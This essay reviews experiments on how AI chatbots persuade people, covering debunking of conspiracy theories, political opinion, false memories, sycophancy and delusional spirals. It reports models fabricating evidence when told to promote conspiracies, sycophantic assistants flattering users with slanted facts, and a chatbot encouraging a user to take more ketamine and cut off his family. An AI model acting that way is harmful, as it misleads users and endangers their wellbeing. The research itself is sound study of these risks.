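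A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments in mind control. The model did not clearly reduce their belief, but the group was so small that the change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

### Facts, rapport and storytelling

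The model gave people facts, but it was also polite and patient, and participants might have deferred to it because they thought a machine was impartial. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 conspiracy believers.

After the usual conversation, belief fell by 10.9 points. It fell by about as much when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the conversation as a debate, and when they told the model to inform people instead of persuading them. But when they told the model to use no evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In those conversations, the model used stories about false beliefs and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11.

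Rapport does not seem to explain the difference. The model built as much rapport without facts as in the usual conversation, but persuaded people much less. When instructed only to inform, it built far less rapport but persuaded people just as well. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so rapport might still contribute something. The researchers also removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so they can't say which of these matters most.

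A conversation may not be necessary. In the second experiment, belief fell by 11.8 points among people who read a single message the model had written about their theory, compared with 14.6 points after a full conversation and 1.4 after a chat about something else. The researchers estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. They suggest that people could be similarly persuasive if they could supply comparable evidence, but few people could do that for whatever theory a stranger named.

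### Conspiracy theories about events in the news

If an AI persuades people mainly with facts, it should be less persuasive when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, in the days after two shootings: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first shooting and 1,042 with such views about the second.

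Both times, belief fell by about 7 points more among people who discussed their theory with Google's Gemini than among people who discussed something else. Discussing the theory with Gemini also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a list of 15 checked facts did. The fall was smaller than in the 2024 experiments. That would be expected if facts matter, but the models and participants were also different.

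People knew little about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so Gemini relied less on evidence than models had in conversations about older conspiracies, and more often pointed out how much was still unknown. Pointing this out is still a kind of reasoning, because not knowing why a gunman acted is no reason to think that somebody sent him. The conversations about Kirk raised people's trust in the official explanation by about 5 points, but those about Trump did not raise it, perhaps because there was hardly any official explanation to trust.

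These models can also get recent events wrong. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini wrongly denied that he had been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

In all these experiments, researchers asked a model to argue for something true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested models arguing both for and against conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a theory they were unsure about. Fact-checking classed about nine in ten of these theories as false.

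One participant gave a rating of 49 to the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for it, the rating rose to 99. The table gives the average changes in belief, in points, and the share of checkable claims that were false when the models argued for a theory.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
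|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The model was about as good at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. In the first two experiments, participants thought that the model arguing for the conspiracy made better arguments and gave them more new information. They had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so they may have liked having their suspicions confirmed.

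The truth did have some advantages. In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The difference was greater when people wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. The share who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, and rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case for it. Perhaps people are more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they half believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

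Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a conspiracy only about a fifth of the time and usually argued against the theory instead. As a result, belief fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to convince. Whether a model will mislead people on request therefore depends partly on its developer.

Everyone in these experiments was undecided at the start, so the results do not show that an AI could convince a firm sceptic.

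### What accuracy and corrections can do

When the model argued for a false theory, instructing it to be accurate cut the rise in belief from about 12 points to under 5, and it remained about as good at debunking. The instruction worked partly because, in about 15% of conversations, the model failed to make the case using true claims and often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

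When the model did argue for the conspiracy, it still had 64% of the effect of the ordinary GPT-4o. It mostly misled people by selecting true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would miss. For example, an assistant might correctly report that the CIA once ran secret experiments on people and leave the reader to infer that it still does.

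Corrections were also effective. After the unguarded GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But participants were corrected immediately, by researchers who knew which false claims each person had heard. Outside an experiment, nobody has that information. The researchers could not ethically leave people misled, so they could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

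An AI can also alter what people think they saw. Psychologists call it the *misinformation effect* when misleading information after an event changes someone's memory of it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports an experiment on witness interviews in which people spent 10 to 20 minutes with a language-model chatbot. They formed about three times as many false memories as a control group, and became more confident in them. The chatbot misled people at a rate of 36.4%.

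A chatbot that followed a fixed script produced no more false memories than a written survey, so the chat format alone can't explain the result. A chatbot's ability to respond to what a witness has just said probably matters more. The experiment was designed to induce false memories, so it shows what could go wrong if the police used a badly designed interviewer, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations distort memory.

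### Political persuasion and the number of claims

Political opinions depend on values as well as facts, so evidence might matter less. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. They told each model to move the person towards one side of an issue. They then measured agreement with that side on a 100-point scale and compared it with the agreement of people who had no persuasive conversation.

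Opinions moved by 8.3 points when researchers simply told models to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when they told models to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques that political campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Tailoring arguments to what the researchers knew about a person added less than half a point on average, which gives little support to the common fear that an AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal details.

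The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better. Each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more movement. This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which Costello and colleagues halved the length of the model's replies without weakening the effect. But those shorter conversations still contained about 18 claims instead of 26. By Hackenburg's estimate, losing that many claims would cost

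8.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2.6 points,

which is well below the 6 or 7 points that the experiment could reliably detect. So the two results are compatible.

Models became less accurate as they made more claims. Across all the experiments, 81% of their claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That works out to at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation when the model was told to focus on facts, compared with about two otherwise.

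The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the experiments on conspiracies, Gemini and Grok made about twice as many false claims as Claude but did not raise belief any further. A model that has to make so many claims probably runs short of well-supported ones and adds weaker ones. The reader can't easily tell them apart during a conversation, so both kinds make the case look stronger.

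As with conspiracy theories, reading a message had most of the effect of a conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The messages therefore had 71% and 66% of the effect of talking (1 ÷ 1.41 and 1 ÷ 1.52), not far from the 79% for conspiracy theories.

Political persuasion faded faster, however. After one month, 36% to 42% of the original change remained, whereas the drop in conspiracy beliefs had barely shrunk after two months. This may be because people keep hearing the other side of a political question but seldom hear a reply to a good rebuttal of their conspiracy theory. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two projects used different questions and participants, which could also account for the difference.

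Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sit through such conversations in everyday life. They paid their participants, who typically spent nine minutes discussing an assigned political issue.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

In ordinary use, people choose their own questions, and usually nobody has told the assistant which side to take. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of use in the United Kingdom. It surveyed 2,499 eligible voters and estimated that up to 13% had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election.

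They then asked 1,147 people to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral, and others used a search engine. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics before and after their research. Research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, whichever tool they had used. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search engine users.

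The phrase "as effectively" in the paper's title is a little too strong. Doing research had an effect of 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. The plausible range for that difference is −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could be a third less effective than search or 50% more effective. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, and the plausible range goes beyond that in both directions. Still, the trial provides no evidence that chatbots misinformed people.

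In further trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and this made no detectable difference to what people believed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hackenburg's results, because the trials measured something else. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, while the researchers measured whether people moved towards true statements and away from false ones. If the model pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, the two effects could cancel out in the average. The same could have happened with the sycophantic version, which supported whatever the user already thought.

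Even an accurate text can influence opinions through what it emphasises. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries from Wikipedia and others read summaries written by GPT-4o. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

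People who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia's, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The average was 3.67 when the researchers told GPT-4o to write from a liberal perspective and 3.36 when they told it to write from a conservative one. Shu and colleagues attribute the ordinary summaries' effect to a liberal bias in the model. But the comparison shows only that GPT-4o's summaries had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's, which are not a perfectly neutral standard.

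The shift is small, and it probably depends on how much readers already know. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had half expected to find no effect. He thinks the researchers found one because the events were unfamiliar, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have changed nothing. He also suggested that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot. The researchers asked for opinions only once, right after the reading, so they could not test this.

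The same summaries may teach people more facts. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than people who read Wikipedia or an expert's blog post. However, in the blog post experiment, the researchers had given ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to include the relevant information. Writing a text around five facts makes them easier to remember. The advantage may be smaller when people ask for a summary without knowing what they will need to remember.

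### Four conversations in four weeks

Nearly all of these experiments involved a single session. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to an assistant once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and kept the same subject every week. After each conversation, they rated how convinced they were of their original arguments and how much their opinion had changed.

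People's ratings mostly stayed close to where they had been the week before, and those who were very convinced rarely became much less so. This suggests that each new conversation does not simply move a person a little further. But participants gave their first rating after the first conversation, so the study did not measure any change during it. A large shift in the first week that then persisted would look like a stable opinion. The study also had no comparison group without conversations, and its website offered participants ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which may have made them harder to persuade.

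People who trusted language models more said that their opinions had changed more. The paper's title claims that only susceptible people can be persuaded, but a correlation with self-reported change is much too weak to establish that. Costello and colleagues also found in their conspiracy experiments that people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade.

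### One belief or a way of reasoning?

If being argued out of a conspiracy theory teaches people to reason better, it should also affect how they judge claims they never discussed. There is some sign of this in the first of the 2024 experiments, where Costello and colleagues also asked participants about 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Among people who had discussed a theory of their own, belief in these 15 fell by about 3 points and was still 2.5 points below its starting level after two months.

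When Costello and colleagues had a model argue *for* a conspiracy, people's belief in other conspiracies rose. People are unlikely to have learned to reason better from invented evidence. A more likely explanation for both results is that a conversation about one conspiracy changes people's general impression of how common conspiracies are.

Later events are a tougher test because nobody could have discussed them in advance. Two months after the first attempt to assassinate Trump, police charged another man with attempting it. Costello and colleagues found that people who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the comparison group's odds of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden. But after a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, people who had discussed Kirk's murder were no less prone to conspiracy theories about the shooting than the comparison group.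 One possible explanation is that the two attempts on Trump had more in common than Kirk's murder and the church shooting did, so people could apply more of what they had learned.

The 2024 experiments also measured open-mindedness. About 12 days after the conversations, participants filled in a questionnaire on how willing they were to revise their beliefs when the evidence went against them. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, reports that people who had discussed their conspiracy theory scored almost the same as the comparison group, with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. The conversations had not made people more open-minded, although they had changed the beliefs of more open-minded people more. However, these were self-reports, not a test of reasoning.

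On this evidence, a conversation mainly changes the belief it addresses and slightly changes some related ones, but people keep reasoning much as they did before. The practice account would predict this, because the AI finds the counterevidence and works out how it applies, and the person only has to follow the argument.

People can also come to doubt more conspiracy theories without getting better at judging them. Someone who reasons well should reject the story about chemicals from aircraft but still accept that tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking. To test this, researchers have to give people both true and false claims and let them judge on their own. Rani and colleagues' month-long study did this with news items and found no lasting improvement.

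## Does an agreeable assistant make people surer of what they already think?

The models that argued people out of conspiracy theories had instructions to disagree with them. Without such instructions, assistants more often side with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant agrees with users, flatters them or favours their views at the expense of accuracy or balance. They trace it partly to preference training, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The worry is that such an assistant will make people surer of their hunches, right or wrong. Some experiments support this, but in the one that covered the widest range of decisions, people moved away from their first inclination.

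### How true examples can mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that an agreeable assistant can make people surer of what they already think, even if they aren't vain or lazy. Suppose a user tells an assistant her hypothesis, and it replies with true examples that fit. If she takes them for a fair sample of the evidence, she will grow more certain even if she reasons perfectly.

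Reasoning perfectly here means following Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. With two rival hypotheses, A and B, the rule is

new belief in A = (old belief in A × chance of the evidence if A is true) ÷ (old belief in A × chance of the evidence if A is true + old belief in B × chance of the evidence if B is true).

Evidence therefore favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely.

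Imagine a game in which the user has to discover a rule for sets of three numbers. Rule A fits only 10 triples, while rule B fits 100, including those 10. She thinks the two rules equally likely, but B is the true one. She says that she suspects A, and the assistant shows her one of the 10 triples that fit it. She assumes that it picked the triple at random from all those that fit the true rule. On that assumption, she had a 1 in 10 chance of seeing this triple if A is true and a 1 in 100 chance if B is true, so

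new belief in A = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 10/11, or about 91%.

A second triple that fits A raises her belief in A to 100/101, or about 99%, even though every example she saw was a true example of rule B. If the assistant had picked at random from B's 100 triples, the first one would have refuted A nine times out of ten.

Her arithmetic is right, but her assumption about the assistant is wrong. If she had known that it would show her a triple that fits A whichever rule was true, she would have put the chance of seeing that triple at 1 in 10 under either rule, and her belief would have stayed at 50%. So the harm depends on what people assume about the assistant as well as on what it does.

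Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief of many such users does not move at all. In the example, users begin with 50% belief in each rule, so half of them name A and half name B. Everyone who names A sees a triple that fits it and moves to 10/11. Those who name B see a random triple from B's 100. One in ten of them happens to get a triple that also fits A, and moves to 10/11 as well, while the other nine rule A out. The average belief in A is then

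0.5 × 10/11 + 0.5 × (1/10 × 10/11 + 9/10 × 0) = 0.5,

exactly where it started. With fair examples of rule B, it would have fallen to 1/11, or about 9%. As the conversations continue, nearly everyone approaches certainty, but about half of them are certain of the wrong rule.

### The rule-discovery experiment

To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Most people proposed triples that fitted the rule they had in mind, such as 8-10-12 for even numbers that go up by two. The true rule was only that the numbers increase, so these triples fitted it too, and people kept believing the wrong rule.

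In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers were even, and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 supplied the triples. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned each of the 557 participants to one of five versions of the chatbot. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

| What the chatbot did | Share who found the rule |
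|---|---|
| Showed random triples of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose triples that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% |
| Chose triples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Confidence changed even more. It rose by 9.5 points among people who saw triples that fitted their guess and by 5.4 points among users of the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points among people who saw contradictory triples and by 56.8 points among those who saw random ones. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but they were aware that they had failed.

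The evidence on discovery is weaker than the evidence on confidence. The theory predicts that people will find the rule less often when the triples fit their guess than when they contradict it, but that difference (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance. People also found the rule less often with the default chatbot than with the contradictory one, but that difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The large gap between the default chatbot and random triples is very unlikely to be due to chance, though Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison.

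The random group also had more dropouts, with 16.1% never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting triples. The people who gave up were probably struggling, so losing them would make the random group look better than it was. But even if a fifth of the group had left without finding the rule, about 24% would still have found it, four times the rate with the default chatbot.

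Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so it is harder to say what the default chatbot's users would have done by themselves. People don't get random samples of the evidence in ordinary life. A person working alone would probably test her own guess with examples that fit it, as Wason's participants did, and might do no better than the default chatbot's users.

### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 Americans. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, people in the first experiment discussed gun control with standard GPT-4o, a version that validated their views, or a version that questioned them. A comparison group talked to GPT-4o about an unrelated topic, owning cats and dogs. The second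 experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the version that validated people made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The version that questioned them made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The ordinary model did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

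The third experiment separated validation from facts. A chatbot that validated people and gave them facts on their side left them with more extreme attitudes than one that disagreed and gave them facts on the other side. Without facts, whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed made no difference to how extreme their attitudes were. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. This supports Batista and Griffiths' explanation that people become surer because they see a slanted selection of the evidence. It also suggests that an assistant with a neutral tone could have the same effect on beliefs as a gushing one.

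### Quarrels with other people

In a personal quarrel, an assistant has fewer facts to select from and usually hears only the user's account. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

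Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a model for eight rounds. The model either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. The differences were larger when people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

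These differences do not show how far affirmation changed people's initial views, because the affirming model may have made people more stubborn or the disapproving one may have made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because they found that people often took a neutral reply for approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic model blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no less able to take that person's perspective. Much of the contrast in Cheng's experiments may therefore have arisen because people benefited from hearing criticism. That still matters when someone takes a quarrel to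 an agreeable assistant instead of a friend who would have told him to apologise.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these experiments, in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks or used no chatbot. People who used the sycophantic version were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral version, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found this effect after brief chats with a sycophantic model.

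The clearer changes were in how users felt about talking to other people. Users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real conversations than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). By the end, they were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, though they spent as much time with others as before. These differences are small, but they suggest that an agreeable assistant may change whom people ask for advice sooner than it changes what they believe. If people asked their friends less often, they would lose a source of disagreement.

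### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested both what people do and what they say they believe after talking to a sycophantic assistant. In one of their thirty decisions, a participant had $3 and could send some of it to a stranger. The researchers would double whatever she sent, but there was a 10% chance it would be lost. If she had said beforehand that she was leaning towards sending a lot, the suggested opening message to the chatbot included this. She talked with the chatbot for about three minutes and then decided.

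The chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning and 38% opposed it. In all thirty decisions, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised.

If people took this at face value, those leaning towards generosity should have become more generous and those leaning towards selfishness more selfish. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. Their final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat and about 0.81 apart after one, so the assistant had brought them closer together. Each side moved by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

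The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, and in ten of those the change was at least marginally significant. It widened by a at least marginally significant amount in only one, which was how much to pay for two bags of coffee. The results did not differ clearly between moral and other decisions, or between questions with a right answer and matters of taste. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted that the chats would drive people further apart.

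Extra sycophancy did cancel the benefit of the advice, however. A version instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning devoted 77% of its considerations to supporting that leaning. After talking to it, people with opposite leanings ended up about as far apart as people who had not chatted at all.

People who used the ordinary version became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but not detectably more confident that the right answer lay on the side they had first leaned towards.

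### Do people allow for flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant made people's choices more alike by giving them information. Choices converged more when the assistant stated more objective facts and when more of the considerations it raised went against the person's leaning. Convergence did not depend on how long people chatted or how many questions the assistant asked, so extra time to reflect does not seem to explain it.

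To explain why the slant did not mislead people, Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people expect an assistant to be sycophantic and discount what it says accordingly.

Suppose a man asks an assistant about plans he is leaning towards, half of which are good. The assistant supports 80% of the good plans and 60% of the bad ones. If he knows this, its support should raise his confidence in a plan only from 50% to 57% (0.8 ÷ 1.4), while an objection should lower it to 33% (0.2 ÷ 0.6). He gets support 70% of the time, so his average confidence remains at 50%, but he is somewhat better at telling good plans from bad. If he wrongly believes that the assistant supports only 20% of bad plans, its support will raise his confidence to 80% and an objection will lower it to 20%. His average confidence rises to 62%, although only half of his plans are good.

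This is a generous view of users, and the evidence for it is indirect. People who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, as one would expect if people learn from experience how slanted assistants are. But frequent users may differ in other ways. Conlon and Schwardmann also built the theory to explain results they already had.

Other experiments give some reason to doubt that people correct for an assistant's tendency to agree with them. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described a model that echoed them as "objective" or "fair". They also told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that a human had written it. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement swayed them just as much. People seem unlikely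 to correct for a slant they do not notice, though they might do it without being able to report it. Researchers could test this directly by telling a random half of users how often the assistant supports bad plans. If people already allow for this, the information should change little.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies asked different questions, and most of the apparent conflict disappears when their comparisons are set side by side.

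| Task | Assistant | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering a number rule | Ordinary | Random examples | Found the rule less often, and confidence rose instead of falling |
| Political opinions | Ordinary | A chat about pets | No clear rise in extremity |
| Political opinions | Told to validate | A chat about pets | More extreme and more certain |
| Personal quarrels | Told to affirm | Told to disapprove | Felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
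| Personal matters, for three weeks | Told to affirm | Told to stay neutral | No more certain |
| Thirty decisions | Ordinary | No chat | Opposite-leaning people ended closer together |
| Thirty decisions | Told to be more sycophantic | No chat | No clear change |

The answer depends most on what the assistant is compared with. An agreeable assistant looks harmful beside a critic or a fair sample of the evidence, but few people have either to hand when they consult one. When researchers compared using an ordinary assistant with getting no advice on the subject, they did not find that the assistant pushed people further in the direction they already favoured.

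The tasks differ too. In the number game, the chatbot's triples were the only evidence, and nothing led the default version to show people triples that contradicted their guess. In the thirty decisions, participants had a full description of the problem, and the assistant could do sums or point out a risk. Even a slanted adviser is useful if it provides information the user doesn't have. So an assistant that helps someone estimate his taxes may still mislead him about whether his colleagues dislike him, because it has little information about that beyond what he has said.

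Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. People risk little by saying how certain they are, while many of the thirty decisions involved real money. An opinion on abortion is also part of how many people see themselves, unlike a decision about how much to save until next week. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm on topics closer to people's identity. No experiment has yet measured political opinions, quarrels and decisions about money in the same people with the same assistant. Such an experiment would show how much the topic matters.

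### Do people prefer to be flattered?

If people prefer the most flattering assistant, companies have a reason to supply it. Cheng's participants rated affirming replies higher in quality than disapproving ones and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the model that wrote them. Rathje's participants also preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. In another of Ibrahim's studies, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots and picked one to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

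Conlon and Schwardmann seem to have found the reverse. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. But the ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, so participants were comparing moderate flattery with heavy flattery.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day week, with one of four versions of the same model: an ordinary one, one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two that were extra sycophantic. People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41 on a five-point scale) and found it less respectful. They did not rate either sycophantic version above the ordinary one. People apparently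 prefer an agreeable assistant to a critical one, but do not like an ordinary assistant more when it is made more agreeable.

The critical version had two advantages. When simulated users repeatedly pressed the models to accept wrong answers, it still gave the right answer 82% of the time at the end, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic. It also lowered people's confidence more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version, although that difference became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they had run.

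This does not mean that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks. Their instructions also changed the model's tone along with its willingness to disagree. People may have disliked how it disagreed, in which case a model that disagreed tactfully could be as popular as one that flattered them.

### Delusions in long conversations

The most serious reports concern people who talked to a chatbot for days or weeks and became convinced of something bizarre. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family,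 though he survived. Ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality, so it is difficult to say how much the chatbot contributed, even in a case this well documented.

Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of delusions involving chatbots, and that people have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. We can't infer from these counts how common the problem is. Many cases must go unreported, but chatbots also have so many users that some would develop delusions in any year even if they never used one. To estimate how much chatbots contribute, researchers would have to compare the rate of new delusions among heavy users with the rate among similar people who use them little.

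Case reports are more useful for working out how a delusion might grow. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes how researchers at King's College London and elsewhere reviewed 17 cases reported in the media. The review's lead author, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, compares the effect to "a sort of echo chamber for one". Long conversations may also give an assistant more of a user's views to echo. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored people's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

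Chandra and colleagues simulated this process. Their imaginary user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices one of the two opinions, more often the one she leans towards. The chatbot has two relevant facts. It either reports one of them at random or says whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing something if necessary. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

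Users almost never became certain of the false answer when the chatbot was impartial, but they did in half of the conversations when it was sycophantic in every round. Batista and Griffiths' proof leads to the same figure, because someone who only hears her own opinions confirmed is as likely to become certain of the false answer as of the true one. Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts made this less common but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still select true facts that supported the user's opinion. A *New York Times* reader who sees only reports of bad reactions to vaccines could be misled in the same way.

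Warning the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced spirals without eliminating them. Some spirals are to be expected even when a user allows correctly for the slant, because someone who is 99% sure of an answer should still be wrong about one time in a hundred. Real people may do worse than the simulated user. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both carried on even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

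The simulated user also gets evidence only from the chatbot, whereas most people have relatives, colleagues and newspapers to contradict them. That may be why three weeks of sycophantic conversation did not make Ibrahim's participants any more certain. Someone like Torres, who has stopped speaking to his family, is much more like the simulated user.

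## Will people who consult the same few assistants come to think alike?

The worry is that millions of people will come to write, believe and overlook the same things, whereas a delusional spiral leaves one person with a belief that hardly anyone else shares. This could happen gradually. Developers would train a few models on overlapping collections of text, so the models would give similar answers. People would adopt some of these answers and write them down, and developers would train new models on that writing, leaving fewer alternatives after each round. Guingrich and colleagues warn that beliefs could also shift more suddenly, because an update to one widely used assistant could change what many people believe at once.

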